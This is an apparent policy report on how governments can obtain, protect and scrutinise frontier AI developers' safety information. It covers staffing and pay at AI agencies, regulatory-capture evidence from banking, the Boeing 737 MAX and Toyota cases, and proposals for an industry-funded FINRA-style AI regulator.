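In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC agreed on a common way to handle banks' most sensitive material, such as network diagrams and the results of simulated attacks on a bank's systems. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets examiners read this material at the bank, view it remotely on the bank's own systems, or accept a summary or redacted copy. Examiners can still take the full document for their files if they need it and their superiors approve.

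When officials read files on the company's systems, there are fewer copies to steal, but the company has more control over the examination. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends viewing systems that record what each examiner opens, and a developer could use such a record to work out what officials suspected. The European Commission can make providers switch off such logging during its model tests. A company that holds the only copy of a document could also alter it later. An agency could guard against this by keeping a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but does not reveal its contents.

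The case for leaving material with the company is strongest for model weights. A stolen test report goes out of date, but a thief who has the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Officials should keep weights out of routine filings, even where the law lets them demand copies, and run their tests on the developer's computers. To check that the company has given them the right model, they could compare a hash of its weights with one recorded when training finished.

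Agencies can also collect less. If the SEC had told companies to put invented numbers in their EDGAR test files, the hacker would have found nothing worth trading on. But officials do not always know what they will need. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people whose names chemical companies had submitted for terrorism checks, so after the breach it had to ask the companies to warn those people. Collecting only summaries carries a different risk, because the company decides what to leave out, as NHTSA found with Cruise.

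#### Storage, logs and deletion

An agency that has to keep sensitive files can store names separately, for instance by filing incident reports under code numbers and keeping the list of companies and employees on another system. This would protect employees who had reported a problem. It would protect the companies less, since a thief could often guess which of the few frontier developers a report described. Analysts would also need access to both systems to see that one company kept having the same accident.

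Access logs would have helped CISA's investigators establish what the hacker had seen. Logs are less effective against someone like Littlejohn, whose job gave him a reason to search the database, unless a person reviews them and asks about unusual searches. An agency also has to restrict access. SIFMA and its partners cited a 2025 inspector general's report that found the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not properly limit which staff could open confidential supervisory files. Close monitoring may discourage a few legitimate whistleblowers, so an agency should tell its staff which disclosures the law protects.

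The chemical-security programme expired in July 2023 (CPO Magazine, *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*), but its files were still on the system when the hacker broke in six months later. Some of the information dated from 2007. A deletion date would have reduced the damage, but old files can be valuable to investigators. Those who explained why Silicon Valley Bank failed, for example, relied on years of supervisory records. An AI agency could move older reports to a computer with no internet connection and delete the most dangerous technical details once the developer retires the model.

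Companies also need a prompt warning when these measures fail. American banks must report serious computer incidents to their regulators within 36 hours, but many had to wait about two months to learn how serious the OCC's breach was. The agencies now promise to warn banks within 72 hours, but this may not prevent another long delay. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the period starts when the breach is discovered, but in the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC statement it starts only when the agency has worked out which banks are affected. Under the second definition, an agency could spend two months reading the stolen emails before warning the banks and still keep its promise. A rule for AI should require the government to warn every company whose files might be at risk immediately and provide details later.

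### When companies mark everything secret

Companies can also cite the risk of leaks as a credible reason to withhold information. In its 2026 paper, SIFMA advises that the results of simulated attacks, detailed network diagrams and the locations of data centres "should not be shared externally". It also claims that no examiner's need to see a bank's plans for replacing its executives could outweigh the harm from a leak. The banking agencies also treat several of these items as highly sensitive, but they expect examiners to be able to read them. If frontier developers took SIFMA's position, officials could not check how well a company protected its model weights, which is one of the main things they need to know.

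A bank tells examiners from the banking agencies which documents it considers highly sensitive. The examiners decide whether they agree and which protections to use, and the bank can appeal to more senior officials if it disagrees. The examiners can see a document even if it is highly sensitive, but its sensitivity affects how they see it and whether they keep a copy.

Claims that information should be kept from the public need a different check. NHTSA and the European Commission expect companies to justify each claim. Under the *Argus Leader* test, American officials can also ask whether the company keeps the information private. A developer would have trouble defending a confidentiality claim for a training method that its researchers had already described at a conference.

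Companies can make confidentiality claims faster than officials can check them, as the thousands of claims by drug manufacturers in Oregon suggest. An AI agency could require an expiry date for every claim and examine a random sample in detail. If much of a company's sample was already public or harmless to disclose, the agency could reject its blanket claims and make the company justify each one again.

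## What in-house technical staff change

An agency with a legal right to see a developer's test results also needs staff who can understand them. Experts can ask precise questions, notice what an answer leaves out, repeat an analysis and recognise a weak claim of secrecy. Egan, Michaels and Withers warned in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) that most expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies. Governments have hired some specialists, but far fewer than their new responsibilities seem to require.

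### What experts do with the information

If an official asks a developer whether its new model could carry out serious cyberattacks, the company can truthfully reply that its tests found no significant risk. A specialist would ask how many attempts the model had at each task, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were switched on and how close it came to succeeding. These details matter because a model's score depends heavily on its "scaffolding", the software that surrounds it and lets it act. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says testers may also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it really failed a task or the question was faulty.

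It takes technical experience to see that a company gave its model too little time on a test, or tested a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. Experience also helps when officials have the raw data and can redo the company's calculation, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. Officials without this experience can still use a checklist to find omissions, such as a company promising four kinds of test and reporting three.

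Lawyers can check whether a company has justified a secrecy claim in the proper form, but an engineer is more likely to know whether other researchers have already published the method the company calls secret.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest case of missing expertise comes from American aviation. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. To make it feel like the older models, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

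The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft but delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from NASA and aviation authorities around the world to examine what had gone wrong. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019) described the agency's involvement as "limited".

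The documents Boeing submitted were also part of the problem, because they contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete system (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, but did not update all of the safety documents. An FAA engineer who read only those documents would have assessed a weaker system than the one on the aircraft.

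The reviewers thought that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a special analysis, because Boeing was using the horizontal tail in a new way. That analysis might have exposed the danger. This is an expert judgement made in hindsight, but it is unusually specific about what better-informed staff would have done.

But more engineers might not have been enough. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) reports that the committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's technical mistakes and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA had sometimes overruled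 its own technical experts, so an agency can employ people who see a problem and still approve the product.

The FAA set up a board of independent specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, as described in its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, about twenty months after the second crash.

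An AI agency could repeat the FAA's mistake if it let a developer's staff, or auditors the developer had chosen, decide which parts of a model to examine. It could delegate routine tests more safely if its own engineers made that decision and knew when the design had changed.

### NASA and Toyota

In March 2010 NHTSA, the road-safety agency, asked NASA to help it find out whether faulty electronics were making Toyota cars accelerate without warning. Toyota had recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick, but some drivers and members of Congress suspected the electronic throttle as well. NHTSA had few people who could examine the throttle's software.

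NASA's engineers spent ten months on the problem. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, tested cars whose owners had complained and exposed vehicles to electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous high-speed incidents, but that this did not rule one out.

NHTSA's own staff could not have produced this analysis, so borrowing NASA's engineers clearly changed what the agency could do, but it is less clear whether their answer was complete. In a 2013 trial over a fatal crash in Oklahoma, the software expert Michael Barr testified for the victims that bugs in the throttle software could cause unintended acceleration. Barr, who had studied the code for much longer than NASA's engineers, said NASA had relied on incorrect information from Toyota about how the car's memory handled errors. The jury found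 Toyota liable, but the verdict did not settle how often, if ever, the software had caused other accidents.

The arrangement also left NHTSA with little lasting expertise once the engineers returned to NASA. In 2012 a National Academies committee advised the agency to set up a standing panel of outside specialists in vehicle electronics. Borrowed experts are better suited to a single difficult question than to a stream of reports, because a temporary team will not be there to notice when a new report contradicts an earlier one.

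### Technologists at competition agencies

The FTC opened its Office of Technology in February 2023 to help with investigations, policy and research. Its technologists worked on the AI partnerships study and published an explanation of the findings. The study covered subjects that would be hard to follow without technical knowledge, such as the difference between access to a model's weights and access to its outputs. But lawyers and economists worked on it too, and the FTC has not published a comparison showing what the study would have missed without the technologists. Most of the evidence that the office has helped other investigations comes from the FTC's own descriptions.

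More concrete evidence comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which began building a unit of data scientists and engineers in 2018. During a study of online advertising, the authority examined how much publishers depended on cookies that track people between websites. In a 2019 experiment, Google had disabled these cookies for randomly chosen users and reported that revenue fell by an average of 52% for 500 large publishers worldwide. The authority obtained the experiment's data and calculated that British publishers earned about 70% less in the short term without the cookies.

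The two figures cover different publishers, so the higher one does not mean Google's was wrong. The comparison does show why a right to raw data is more useful to an agency with analysts. The authority could answer a British question that Google's published average did not address. It used the result in its July 2020 report, which called for new powers over large technology companies. Parliament granted such powers in 2024, but many other things influenced that law, and nobody can isolate the data unit's effect.

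These cases are better evidence of what experts can do than of how many an agency needs, because none of them is an experiment. Agencies tend to call in experts for their hardest problems, and an investigation that goes wrong attracts more study than one that goes well.

### Who works at the AI agencies

The table gives the latest available figures for the main national and European bodies.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Pay for specialists |
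|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's total (July 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Up to about $195,000 on the standard federal scale (2025) |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff (2025–26); about 250 people in all (August 2025) | Roughly $80–90 million a year (2026) | £65,000 to £145,000 (2026) |
| AI Office | 71 in the two enforcement units (August 2026); over 140 in all (June 2026) | €46.5 million at its start | $55,000 to $120,000 (2025) |
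| FTC | About 1,100 planned across the whole agency (May 2025) | $383.6 million requested for 2026 | Mostly the standard federal scale |

There are no comparable public figures for the offices in California and New York that receive developers' reports. Their needs also differ from a testing institute's, since they mainly have to read and question what companies send them.

#### CAISI

The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and by November the center still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also lost other staff and stopped publishing its test reports.

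In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Supporters hope that closer contact with the president will bring the center more influence and money. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or suppress its findings for political reasons.

CAISI's experts had struggled to influence decisions before that. The team includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and many people in Washington rate it highly. But according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's tests appear to have had little effect on the White House's decision to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The documents that accompanied those models listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI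 had found. Developers choose what to put in these documents, so this is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, but it does show that UK AISI found faults that companies thought worth reporting.

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts it at just over one sixth. The difference probably comes from the loan, which raises CAISI's funding for 2026 from $10 million to about $15 million. If UK AISI still had about 250 staff in July, CAISI had at most about 80.

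CAISI's budget could grow. The president requested $27 million for 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*), while the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million.

#### The other bodies

UK AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and more than 100 according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. By then it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The UK has the largest expert team of any government, but UK AISI cannot compel companies to answer, so the UK has fewer legal rights to information than the European Commission.

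The Commission's AI Office has the opposite problem. Agence Europe reported in June that most staff in the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But they work alongside lawyers and policy staff on a much broader law. The office plans to recruit about 40 contract staff during 2027, which would bring the two enforcement units to about 111 people if nobody left. A study that Christoph cites recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and a member of the European Parliament has called for 200 in the two units.

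Even those 40 posts depend on a budget that the EU had not agreed when it advertised them. McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the office was adding 38 people. It is unclear whether these are mostly the same posts.

The FTC's chairman told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the agency to about 1,100 people, from about 1,300 the previous autumn. These figures cover all staff, so they do not show how many technologists have left. Members of Congress have also complained that other parts of the US government lost nearly 500 technology employees after the firings of 2025, according to PYMNTS. One asked how the administration could expect to recruit technologists who had just watched it dismiss their colleagues.

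### Pay, speed and nationality

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and that a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions. Pay above $1 million is at least five times the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. UK AISI's highest salary, £145,000, is worth about the same as that federal maximum. The EU AI Office pays less, although its staff owe little tax.

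No government is likely to match the companies' salaries, but some specialists accept a large pay cut. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, and Jade Leung joined it from OpenAI and also became the prime minister's AI adviser. Such specialists may care more about access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and a chance to influence policy than about pay. CAISI has less to offer them while it cannot publish and the White House makes decisions without it.

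An agency can also lose good candidates by hiring slowly. The AI Office takes several months to recruit someone, and some applicants have accepted other jobs while waiting. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and it had filled the role by August 2026 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). At least two of its employees moved to UK AISI in 2025.

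The Commission also limits the new posts to EU citizens, who will start on one-year contracts, extendable to a maximum of six years, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). UK AISI can consider almost any nationality for many technical roles. The EU might gain more from relaxing the citizenship rule, or from hiring faster, than from a modest pay rise.

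### How many people the reports would need

A rough calculation shows how much the necessary staff depends on what an agency does with the reports. It uses the following assumptions:

- Five developers file reports, which is about how many frontier laboratories Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts.
- Each sends four summaries of internal risk, four incident reports and six reports on new or updated models a year, making 70 documents in all.
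- One specialist has 1,500 working hours a year for this task, after holidays, training and meetings.
- One specialist costs $350,000 a year including overheads, the Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI.

The numbers of incident and model reports are guesses, as are the hours in the table.

| What staff do with each document | Hours each | Hours a year | Specialists needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
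| Read it and file it | 8 | 560 | 0.4 | $0.1 million |
| Check it against earlier reports, question the company and sample its logs | 60 | 4,200 | 2.8 | $1 million |
| Repeat the main tests or analyse the raw data | 400 | 28,000 | 18.7 | $6.5 million |

A state office could read all the reports with one part-time specialist and check them with three full-time ones. California or New York could afford this, so a lack of money would be a poor reason to leave the reports unread. Repeating the tests would take far more, nearly half of the AI Office's safety unit or about two thirds of CAISI's annual appropriation, and both bodies have other work to do.

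The calculation probably understates the cost of repeating tests because it leaves out computing power and test design. The Institute for Progress proposes spending $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards at CAISI, and another $13.7 million on running evaluations and tracking AI developments, including foreign models.

Incident reports could also sharply increase the workload. California's narrow definition of an incident may produce very few reports, but if a broader law produced 200 a year, checking those alone would occupy eight specialists. The agency would first have to sort the serious reports from the trivial ones, which also requires expertise.

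Annual averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. If three developers released models in the same fortnight, an agency would need about 15 people to repeat all the developers' tests in that time. If the law let developers go ahead once a testing deadline had passed, an agency with fewer testers would leave some models unexamined.

An agency does not need to repeat every test. With about five specialists, it could check all 70 documents and repeat the tests behind seven of them, chosen partly at random. Developers would not know which results officials would verify, so they would have reason to be careful with all of them.

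### Ways to find more experts

**Special pay scales** have helped UK AISI compete for staff. It adds a technical allowance to the ordinary civil service salary, and at the top level the allowance is almost half of total pay. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, can pay senior scientists more than the usual federal maximum. These schemes narrow the pay gap with universities and smaller companies, but not with frontier developers. They can also cause resentment among colleagues doing similar work on the normal scale.

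**Secondments** bring in people who would not join permanently. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and the center already offers guest researcher posts, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Secondees will have recent knowledge, which matters because the field changes quickly. However, an agency staffed mainly by secondees will keep losing knowledge of what each company has said before, and those from industry may have conflicts of interest. Secondments work best when permanent staff keep the records and make the decisions.

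Contractors can handle a sudden increase in work or a narrow subject such as the security of model weights. The agency still needs someone who can write a precise contract and recognise a poor result. Using contractors also gives more people access to secrets, and the IRS's largest known leak came from a contractor.

**Shared expert pools** would suit California, New York and Illinois, which will receive similar reports from the same companies. Three separate offices would need a total of eight or nine specialists to check everything. A joint team could do most of that work with about three, and each state would still make its own legal decisions. The states would first need clear authority to share confidential reports with one another. In Europe, the 60-member scientific panel already gives the AI Office access to specialists it could not employ full time, but panel members have other jobs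 and cannot follow every company from week to week.

**AI-assisted review** could save the most time. A model could compare each quarterly summary with the last one, list any promised tests that are missing, and search logs too long for a person to read. If this halved the time needed to check a document, one or two specialists could check all 70, and a small office could use the saved time to repeat tests.

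An agency using an AI tool to find omissions in reports would have to choose the model carefully, because the strongest models belong to the companies under review. It should not send one developer's secrets to a rival's servers, or rely on a developer's own model to judge that developer's safety. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, though this might be less capable. Staff would also need to know how often the tool was wrong. They could remove important facts from some old reports, mix these with complete ones, and count how many omissions the tool found and how many it reported wrongly.

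## Whether close contact makes regulators serve the industry

Many of the specialists who could check a frontier developer's claims used to work for one or could soon do so. If an agency hires them and they spend months with the same company, they may start to protect its interests. Research on American banks suggests that such regulatory capture does happen. Supervisors have been more lenient when they depended on banks' fees or worried about the local economy, but examiners who might later work for a bank do not seem to be softer overall.

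### Four routes to capture

Regulators can come to serve an industry for at least four reasons:

- They hope for a job. An examiner may avoid annoying a company that could later offer a much higher salary.
- They need information. Officials who rely on a company's staff to explain its systems may drop a question that could end the cooperation.
- They share the industry's outlook. People who work together every day may come to see problems in the same way, even if nobody offers or expects a favour.
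- They need the industry's money. An agency that lives on fees may go easy on the firms that pay the most.

The right remedy depends on the cause, because a ban on moving between regulator and industry jobs does not change an outlook that regulators share with the industry. Leniency can also have causes other than industry influence, such as a shortage of skilled staff. In Tarullo's account of Silicon Valley Bank, the examiners mainly feared displeasing their own superiors.

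### When two agencies rate the same bank

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule decides who comes next, so a consistent gap between their ratings must come from the examiners, not the banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the CAMELS ratings that both groups gave between 1996 and 2010.

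Federal examiners were tougher. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. On average, they rated a bank worse by about a third of the typical variation in its score. The gap was widest for management quality, the rating that depends most on judgement. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal examiners' decisions.

Where state examiners were most lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and more could not repay the government money they had received during the 2008 crisis. Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment was the strongest explanation for the leniency, and that agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks.

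The study is limited as evidence on capture because it compares two groups of officials, so it would miss any leniency they shared, and because the banks were mostly small and healthy. But it shows that officials can favour an industry out of concern for local jobs, without expecting anything for themselves. California's officials could face the same temptation, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have their headquarters there, although the state's attorney general did sue OpenAI. Federal officials would care less about one state's economy, but they might hesitate to slow down a company that they saw as important in competition with China.

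### Future jobs can reward tough examiners

The movement of staff between regulators and companies, known as the revolving door, drew intense scrutiny after the 2008 crisis (Liberty Street Economics, *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, 2015). In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for a bank regulator. They found that more regulators moved to the private sector at times and in states where enforcement was strict. This counts against the critics' assumption that examiners earned bank jobs by being lenient, which would have led to fewer moves under strict enforcement.

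The three economists think their results better fit a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which examiners learn complicated rules on the job and banks pay for that knowledge. They also point out that state regulators who gave harsher ratings lost more staff to the private sector. Under this explanation, though, officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to make the rules more complicated.

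These patterns do not prove that examiners get hired because they were tough. A bank in trouble with its supervisor may need to hire a former examiner, whether that person was tough or lenient. Lucca and colleagues concede that their test is somewhat naive and could miss smaller distortions, such as an examiner going easy on one bank.

In a 2017 study, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that measures of a financial firm's risk tended to fall soon after it hired a former regulator. This would make sense if firms hired former regulators for their expertise in managing risk, although a firm that had already decided to be more careful might also hire one.

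Outside banking, however, a 1986 study that Lucca and colleagues cite found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later joined the industry voted more in its favour during their last year in office. The difference may arise because a commissioner's vote can be worth a great deal to particular companies, whereas a bank examiner mainly offers skill. An AI official who could approve or delay a model's release would be more like the commissioner.

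### Supervisors who live on fees

Banks pay some of their supervisors directly, and the fee rises with the bank's size. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela used the points where the fee rate changes to separate the effect of the fee from that of size. They found that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees, and that these banks took more risk.

Fees give a company more influence over its regulator when the company can switch to another. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous supervisors became more critical of its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. The same office oversaw Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and a congressional investigation blamed it largely on delays in making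 the bank correct its problems. Congress later abolished the office.

A frontier developer has a similar choice when it selects and pays its own auditor, as the White House accord and several bills in Congress would allow. An auditor with a reputation for harsh reports could lose a client that provides much of its income.

### Inside the New York Fed

Two accounts from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York give some idea of how deference develops in meetings, which statistics cannot show. In 2009 the bank's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Staff told Beim's team that examiners deferred to the banks and to their own managers, and waited for a consensus before raising concerns. One employee said they "saw the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the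 job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In one, officials discuss how to question Goldman about a deal that Segarra's superior considered legal but shady. One official worries that the questions will discourage the bank from volunteering such information, even though the New York Fed could have demanded it. In another, the same superior presses Segarra to soften her finding that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest.

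The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her solely because of her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whether she was right about Goldman.

Journalists chose the extracts from Segarra's recordings, and the extracts cover only one team. Beim relied on what staff remembered and had no other agency to compare the New York Fed with. But the two accounts describe similar behaviour, and Segarra made her recordings after Beim had warned the New York Fed about it. Recruiting outspoken examiners will achieve little if their managers can overrule them without giving a written reason.

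### Remedies and their cost in expertise

Cooling-off periods are the most popular remedy. American law bars senior bank examiners for one year from joining a bank they recently supervised. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, calling for a lifetime ban. A short ban gives examiners less reason to please a future employer and makes any secrets they remember less useful. The leak of New York Fed documents to Goldman shows why the second benefit matters.

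A long ban could drive away the staff an agency most needs. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of the regulators in their sample who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best-educated regulators left soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the economists' warning that limits on changing jobs could make it even harder to attract and keep talented staff. Since there is only weak evidence that the prospect of future jobs makes examiners more lenient, a lifetime ban would probably do more harm than good.

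An agency can limit shared outlook by rotating examiners to another company before they become too comfortable. Wills's full paper on AI supervision suggests a move at least every five years. The agency loses some knowledge of the company with each move, so it should not move a whole team at once. If one member of a three-specialist team moved each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and two people who knew the company would always remain.

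Second reviewers can check whether a team has become too trusting, but they need to work alongside the main examiners, not replace them. Before the rotation policy, state and federal supervisors both oversaw the same bank every year. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating visits made supervision more lenient than having the tougher agency visit every time. For AI, a second review need not take much staff time. The earlier estimate was 70 documents a year and 60 hours to check each one, so repeating the check on a random 14 would take 840 hours, or just over half of one specialist's year.

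Under a fixed levy, a regulator's budget doesn't depend on how it treats any one company. Congress could set the formula in law and send the money to the agency even while a company was disputing a finding. The agency would keep its expertise, and the revenue could pay for more.

### Why AI is a harder case

An AI specialist in government has more reason than a bank examiner to avoid offending a company, because the specialist has only about five frontier developers to apply to later, while the examiner has hundreds of banks. A cooling-off rule is also harsher in such a small industry. Officials who compare all the developers learn secrets about each of them, but banning those officials from joining any of them would keep them out of frontier research for a year. The government could reduce the hardship by continuing to pay their salaries during that year.

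Developers often pay staff partly in shares, which creates a problem for people moving into government as well as out of it. Federal law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their finances. An official who still owned OpenAI shares could not examine OpenAI, and might not be able to examine its rivals either, because a harsh finding against Google could help OpenAI. Asking recruits to sell their shares would solve this, but some would refuse the job.

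The small pool of experts also makes officials more likely to share the industry's outlook, since they may be examining the work of former colleagues and friends. However, people who leave AI companies do not always sympathise with them. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". An agency could hire some staff from industry and some from universities or security work, so that no single view dominated.

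Dependence on developers for information may be the most immediate danger. Staff at CAISI and UK AISI, like embedded assessors, need developers' consent for access, so they may soften a report to keep it even if they never want a job at the company. A legal right to examine models would reduce this danger more than any restriction on careers.

Wills accepts that the gaps in pay and expertise make capture a particular risk in AI, but does not think the risk outweighs the benefits of supervision. The banking evidence mostly supports this view. Tougher examiners made banks recognise more bad loans and hold more capital, and the examiners needed close access to do so.

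### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

In 2026 several developers and officials proposed a regulator that the industry would pay for and help run. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join and fund FINRA, and the SEC supervises it.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) traces how quickly the idea of a FINRA-like body for frontier AI spread. Thomas proposed it in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg then reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan, under which the SEC would oversee the new body. Claims Journal's *US Considers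 Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that it was unclear what tests the plan would require or how the government would fund the body.

By mid-September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In October, the administration had still not committed to the idea. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force and once led the SEC, might allow the industry to set up such a body.

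#### The case for it

Supporters mainly want a regulator that can afford experts and act quickly. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. The academic paper *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules.

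A private body might also be harder for a president to control. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies, but under Thomas's plan only the new body's board could remove its members. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

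Thomas includes several protections against capture by the industry. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A government supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer was inadequate. A levy on suppliers of computing power, within limits fixed by law, would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Examiners would look at training and internal models as well as products. No American law in force in 2026 gives officials such broad access.

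#### The case against it

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety to form a "cartel". A large developer can easily afford a demanding test that would ruin a small competitor. Thomas agrees that established companies would want to set the membership threshold to suit themselves, and therefore proposes leaving that decision to the government supervisor. Tom Wheeler, former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the labs need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest.

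One of Thomas's protections could also make capture worse. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This would stop the supervisor from filling the board with political allies, but it would let developers reject anyone who seemed likely to be tough on them. Independent governors would be hard to find anyway, because FINRA's definition of independence excludes people with material business ties to its members, and many AI experts have such ties to AI developers.

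Companies could also challenge the plan under the Constitution. Thomas explains that courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval, and that some have indicated the government must also be able to edit those rules. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Congress could satisfy the courts by giving the supervising agency more control over the body, but this would make the body less independent of the White House, because the president can dismiss the people who run the agency.

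A private regulator would need new secrecy rules too. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to FINRA, so journalists could not use it to request files from a similar AI regulator. The Trade Secrets Act would probably not cover the regulator's staff. Congress would have to set penalties for leaks and decide what the regulator must report to the public and to Congress.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. This would avoid giving developers seats on the board. But Thomas doubts Congress would do it, since it has repeatedly granted such freedoms to self-regulatory bodies and never to a direct regulator.

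The version the government could create soonest would also be the weakest. Thomas suggests that, without waiting for Congress, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and the government could make compliance with approved standards a condition of its contracts. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government and others take part. But until Congress made membership compulsory, a developer that disliked a finding could withdraw its money, information and consent together.
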